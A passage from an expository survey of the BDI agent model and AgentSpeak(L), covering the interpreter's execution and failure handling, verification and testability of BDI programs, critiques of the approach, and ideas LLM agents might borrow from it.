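| P1 | Waste appears in lane X | The robot is in X and the bin is in Y | Pick up the waste, get to Y, drop the waste |
| P2 | New goal: be in lane X | The robot is in X | Nothing to do |
| P3 | New goal: be in lane X | The robot is in Y, which is not X; lane Z is next to Y and has no car | Move from Y to Z, then take up the goal of being in X again |

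The agent makes its choices through three selection functions. The first picks the next event to handle, the second picks one of the plans that apply to it, and the third picks which intention to advance by a step. Rao leaves the designer to define these functions, although they can affect behaviour as much as the plans do. For instance, if the robot's beliefs list the neighbours on both sides of each lane, P3 allows a robot heading from b to d to step back to a, and only the second function can prevent this.

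Suppose the robot is in lane a, has just acquired the goal of being in the adjacent lane b, and believes there is no car in b. The run goes as follows:

1. The interpreter takes the new goal from the set of events and compares it with the triggering events. P2 and P3 match if X stands for b, so both are relevant plans.
2. It checks their contexts. P2 fails because the robot is not in b. P3 succeeds with the substitution {X/b, Y/a, Z/b}, which Rao calls an applicable unifier: the robot is in a, and the next lane to enter is b.
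3. P3 becomes an intention, and its first step is the action of moving from a to b.
4. The robot moves, and the environment sends back a belief update that puts it in lane b. The update is itself an event, but no plan has it as a trigger.
5. The last step of P3 takes up the goal of being in b again. P2 and P3 are relevant as before, but now only P2 applies. Its body contains nothing to do, so the intention is complete.

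Rao names P1 as the applicable plan in the last step, but P1 is for picking up waste, and his description fits P2.

If the interpreter took up the goal again before the belief update arrived, the robot would still believe it was in a. P3 would apply a second time, and the robot would try to repeat a move it had already made.

### When a run goes wrong

If a car is in lane b at the start, neither P2 nor P3 applies. The original interpreter has already removed the goal from the set of events, and Rao does not define what the plan-selection function should do when it has no plans to choose from. Even if the car leaves a moment later, the goal is no longer in the set to trigger P3. The original language also has no rules for an action that fails, for example because the robot's wheels jam.

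Another fault of the main loop is that it runs only while the set of events is not empty. Suppose the robot has picked up some waste under P1 and has just reached the bin. Completing the subgoal may use up the last event, and the loop then stops with the robot still holding the waste, because dropping it is an action in an unfinished intention. Dos Santos, Hübner and de Brito explain in *Directions for implementing BDI agents in embedded systems with limited hardware resources* that a BDI agent should keep running after it completes a plan or an action.

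In *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* (1998), Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck identified omissions in Rao's account of the language. They rewrote the language in Z, a notation that describes a program as typed data and operations on it. This makes gaps easier to find because the specification must define what each operation does to the agent's state. They then generalised the result into a specification of a BDI architecture that others could extend.

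Practical BDI systems already had a way to handle failure, which *An AgentSpeak Meta-interpreter and Its Applications* describes. When a plan fails, the agent tries other applicable plans until one succeeds or none is left. If none succeeds, the plan that set the subgoal fails too. For example, if no plan gets the robot to the bin, P1 fails, and the agent can look for another way to deal with the waste.

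Jason, an interpreter written in Java, turned AgentSpeak(L) into a language for building complete systems. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge considered the original too abstract for that purpose. When a plan fails, Jason produces an event that removes the plan's goal, and the programmer can write another plan to handle that event. For the robot, this second plan could wait until the car has passed and then set the goal again. Rao's syntax already allowed a goal's removal to trigger a plan, but he had not defined when that event would occur.

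Hübner and his co-authors also show how to write plans for declarative goals, which count as achieved only when the agent believes that the desired state holds. In the original language, an agent completes a goal when it reaches the end of a plan, whether or not the plan worked, so programmers have to build in a check themselves. P3 does this by taking up the goal again after every move, and P2 then checks the robot's position.

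Jason needs more memory and processing power than cheap embedded hardware usually has. For boards such as the Arduino UNO, dos Santos and his co-authors propose compiled agents with fixed limits on the number of events and intentions. When the intention store is full, they recommend discarding a new intention, because dropping one already running could stop a vehicle abruptly. They add that priorities could improve this rule, since the new intention is sometimes more important.

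### How the language relates to the logic

Rao claimed that the proof rules of AgentSpeak(L) correspond one-to-one with the steps of its interpreter. Each rule leads from one combination of events, beliefs, intentions and actions to the next, and the interpreter makes the same transitions when it runs. A designer can therefore use the rules to prove what an agent will do, except in cases for which Rao defined no rule, such as a goal with no applicable plan.

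AgentSpeak(L) has no operators for belief, desire or intention, so the match does not extend to the 1991 logic. Rao leaves the designer to ascribe these states to the program, for example by regarding its adopted plans as its intentions.

To test AgentSpeak(L) against the nine principles from the asymmetry thesis, Bordini and Moreira first had to define exactly what it means for an agent to have a belief, desire or intention, in terms of the rules for running a program. Their results depend on those definitions. A property that a designer has proved about an agent in the 1991 logic therefore may not hold for the AgentSpeak(L) program, and the designer has to prove it again under definitions of this kind.

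## How other researchers judged the approach, and what it offers LLM agents

Researchers in the field gave their main award to Rao and Georgeff's logic rather than to their programs. In 2007, the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems gave its Influential Paper Award to their 1991 paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. It shared the award with Rosenschein and Genesereth's *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985) and Grosz and Kraus's *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Actions* (1996). No other paper by Rao or Georgeff won the award up to 2023, including their 1995 paper, which presents the interpreter and describes OASIS.

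The foundation honoured Cohen and Levesque's 1990 paper in 2006 and Bratman, Israel and Pollack's 1988 paper in 2008. The award recognises lasting influence, which may come from a proof, a working system or a new way of thinking about a topic. The award is therefore good evidence that researchers took up the 1991 logic, but weaker evidence that the logic helps anyone build better agents.

### The panel debate

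A panel in the late 1990s had already asked whether the BDI model was out of date. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, contains the panel's questions and three of the replies. The model's principles had hardly changed since the mid-1980s, while many other architectures had appeared. The basic model made no provision for learning or for dealing with other agents. Theory and practice were also poorly connected. According to the panel's questions, BDI lacked a well-understood model of computation like the one underlying logic programming, although Rao had published AgentSpeak(L) in 1996.

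Georgeff replied that software increasingly had to cope with complexity and change, which only agents could do. A conventional subroutine keeps no record of why it is running. Someone who misses a train can find another way to travel because they know where they are and remember where they wanted to go. A program that stores neither its current situation nor its goal can recover only if its programmer foresaw the failure. To support the need for intentions, he cited his grid experiments with Kinny. He also counted ready-made plans as a fourth component, alongside beliefs, desires and intentions.

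This is a good argument against conventional programs, but the panel had also asked about rival agent architectures, some of which also store goals. Milind Tambe, who worked on Soar, an architecture for modelling human cognition, matched the two designs part by part. Soar's current state contains the beliefs, its selected operators are the intentions, and the conditions for terminating an operator are the commitment strategy. Soar's builders had started from psychology and experiment rather than philosophy and logic, so the match suggests that beliefs, desires and intentions are useful things to represent. But it gives a designer no reason to prefer a BDI system to Soar.

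Pollack criticized the theory more sharply, arguing that researchers had paid great attention to when an agent should drop an intention and much less to its other reasoning, such as deciding when to add detail to a partial plan. She thought formal work was unlikely to have much impact unless it supported specific algorithms. The 1991 logic is open to this objection because it includes no procedure that an agent could run.

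### Learning

A BDI agent with a fixed plan library and fixed selection functions can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Pollack answered that Bratman's theory only has to be compatible with learning, and that she saw nothing in it to prevent an agent from learning. Tambe noted that Soar already had a learning mechanism, which BDI systems appeared to lack.

Later work supports Pollack. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, found machine learning in every part of the architecture, from forming beliefs to choosing actions, with dozens of new frameworks appearing each year. For example, a neural network can turn a camera image into a belief that the rest of the agent can use. However, the survey includes systems whose builders never mention BDI, as long as their parts correspond to it, so an agent that keeps a written description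 of its surroundings counts as having beliefs. In most BDI systems, programmers still write the plans in advance.

One experiment suggests that such plans can help an agent that learns. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an earlier system, NatBDI, which matches plans written in ordinary language against the agent's beliefs. When no plan applies, it uses behaviour it has learned from rewards. With only 13 plans, it did substantially better than learning alone on a set of simulated science tasks. But people had written those plans by hand for particular tasks, so part of the gain came from their knowledge of the tasks.

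### Checking and testing BDI programs

Rao and Georgeff expected explicit mental states to make a system easier to verify. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes one way to use them. A designer writes the agent in Gwendolen, a BDI language. Before deployment, the designer uses a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder to examine the program exhaustively and determine, for example, whether the agent will eventually believe that it has reached its destination.

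*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains that the interpreter keeps beliefs, goals and intentions in standard data structures, which the model checker can read. "The agent believes it has arrived" is therefore a statement about the contents of a data structure. This avoids the gap between the 1991 logic and the running program, because the designer checks the same code that the agent will run. But the result concerns the agent's beliefs, so a robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy the property while standing in the wrong place.

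Developers more often rely on testing, and BDI programs are hard to test because they try another plan when one fails. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, counted the paths through such programs, where a path is one possible sequence of actions that succeed or fail. One of their examples has three levels of goals, with two applicable plans for each goal. Each plan at the bottom is a single action. Every other plan alternates three actions with two subgoals. In total, the program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions.

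If a goal at the bottom has plans A and B, the agent can achieve it in two ways without retries. With retries, it can succeed in four ways: A works, B works, A fails and then B works, or B fails and then A works. It can also fail in two ways, depending on which plan it tries first.

A plan one level up needs both of its subgoals, so it has 4 × 4 = 16 successful paths. It can break down at any of its five steps, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 failing paths. The goal above it succeeds if the first plan works (2 × 16 paths) or if one plan fails and the other works (2 × 31 × 16 paths), making 1,024 in total. Repeating the calculation for the top goal gives over six trillion:

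| Level of goal | Successful paths without retries | Successful paths with retries |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 | 1,024 |
| Top | 128 | 6,332,669,231,104 |

A conventional program with 62 statements and no loops has at most about seven billion paths. Real BDI programs are less regular than this example, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business-process application at Daimler with 57 goals. They estimated that it had between 10¹² and 3 × 10²⁰ successful paths, depending on how many actions each plan contained.

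The retries that cause this growth also make the agent robust. In a larger example, with three plans for each goal and a 5% chance of failure for each action, the top goal failed 72% of the time without retries and 0.81% with them. That calculation assumes the agent always has another applicable plan until it has tried them all. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan applies, the failure rate with retries rises to 12.8%.

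Covering every path is a very strict testing standard. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) repeated the analysis for branch coverage, which requires the tests to take every branch of the program at least once. The 62-action BDI program then needed only 141 tests, while a conventional program of the same size, with a realistic share of error-handling code, needed at most 122. The BDI program needed more tests at three of the four sizes he compared. At the other size, 776 actions, it needed 1,585, while the conventional program needed up to 6,940.

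Branch coverage is usually a minimum standard, and it suits agents poorly because their behaviour depends on what they have already done. A plan may work when the agent tries it first but fail after another plan has changed the situation. Winikoff and Cranefield concluded that testing cannot establish that a whole BDI system is correct. In 2014 they considered formal methods promising but not yet usable on agent systems of industrial size. Explicit mental states give a model checker something definite to examine, but the usual way of running BDI plans makes testing harder.

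### What LLM agents might borrow

An LLM agent makes its decisions mainly by using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text. The agent usually keeps any plan it has as text in the model's input, along with the user's request and the results of earlier actions.

Dignum and Dignum (2026), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, argue that LLM agents lack explicit goals and commitments and should take them from BDI. In one of their examples, an agent booking flights to a conference might choose a return flight after the last session on one occasion, and on another choose one on the final morning because it is on sale. In another example, an agent asked to arrange a meeting with someone who is busy books one with someone else instead of trying another day. An agent with an explicit goal could work out which changes of plan still serve it, and when to give up.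 They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using an LLM for the practical details of complex actions, while the agent checks the results.

They support this with invented examples and no experiments, so it is unclear how often current models make these mistakes. A BDI agent would also book the wrong return flight if nobody had told it that the traveller must stay to the end. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that traditional agents have this weakness and may lack the knowledge to act in situations their programmers did not foresee.

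Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, gives a more detailed design. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls (requests to other software). Once the agent adopts a plan, it follows a series of checked steps unless new evidence, a failed precondition or another trigger makes it reconsider. In his example, an agent responds to an overheating vehicle. The language model proposes a cause and some tests. The surrounding program checks each request, runs a simulation, and limits the vehicle's operation with a reversible command if the risk is too high. If a check fails, the program takes no action and alerts a person. This too is an argument for a design, without a trial of the system.

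Agiollo and Omicini also map the BDI states onto LLM agents, and they warn against discarding mental concepts just because a model performs well without them. They accept that discarding them may be quicker and harmless in simple systems with few agents, but they think developers need these concepts to design larger systems properly.

The main objection to borrowing the whole architecture is that prewritten plans fail in situations they don't cover. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, recall that the expert systems of the 1980s failed when a question fell outside their rules, and that collecting enough rules from human experts took too much work. A BDI plan library has the same problem. Rao's waste-collecting robot can do nothing if no plan applies, whereas a language model can at least propose a next step. The history of expert systems lends this objection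 some support, though it is not a direct comparison of BDI and LLM agents.

LLM agents also now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, generally without a BDI interpreter. This counts against the claim by Lawton and colleagues that structured architectures are essential for long tasks. They calculate that a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 30 steps right (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects an error, but a programming agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. Explicit intentions could still help, particularly in work where mistakes take longer to show up.

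A further objection is that an LLM agent's stored intention may not drive its behaviour. In PRS, the interpreter carries out the next step of an intention, so the stored intention produces the action. A language model, however, can write that it will book a flight after the last session and then request an earlier one. Someone who checks only the written intention would miss this. The objection is conceptual, and it matters less in a design like Nowaczyk's if the surrounding program refuses every request that is not part of the adopted plan. The stored plan then limits what the agent can do, whatever led the model to make the request.

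### Experiments with added structure

*LAMB* (2026) reports a test of whether an agent's stored beliefs affect its behaviour, using 200 simulated household tasks. The full agent completed 95.5% of the tasks within 50 actions, while a version retrained without the belief input completed 82.0%. A version with an unstructured store completed only 51.5%, so merely adding stored state did not help. The result supports keeping a well-organised record of the world, but the agent has no full BDI layer, and its beliefs are learned numerical codes rather than statements a person could inspect.

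Other additions have made agents worse. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) started with a simple loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools to investigate data. Adding modules for planning, memory or several cooperating agents mostly lowered performance, although planning brought small gains in some settings. The researchers suggest that the modules affected the model's confidence, so that it stopped too early or reasoned too much or too little. None of these modules was a BDI interpreter, but the experiment shows that explicit structure can lower performance even when each part seems useful.

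Lawton and colleagues built an agent much closer to the BDI design. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, extracts beliefs and a desire from a question, turns the desire into an intention, and looks for a suitable plan in a library. If it finds none, it writes one, so a programmer doesn't have to foresee every task. After each step, the surrounding program checks for the required result. About 90% of these checks only confirm that a belief with the right name exists, so they can pass when its value is wrong.

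They tested the agent on 53 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps and the use of tools. It answered five correctly (9.4%) whether its plan library was empty or held 52 plans from an earlier run on the benchmark. In that earlier run, it had up to three attempts at each question and feedback on wrong answers, and it answered seven correctly (13.2%), only one of them on a second attempt.

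The plan library did improve the reasoning on at least one question, about how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record pace. Without the library, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered about 0.0004. With it, the agent found the right quantities and calculated 16.95, but the scoring required 17, so both answers counted as wrong. Lawton and colleagues blame most of the failures on unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools, and say the accuracy is not a measure of BDI itself. They also didn't test the agent without the BDI loop, so it is unclear from the scores whether the loop helped.
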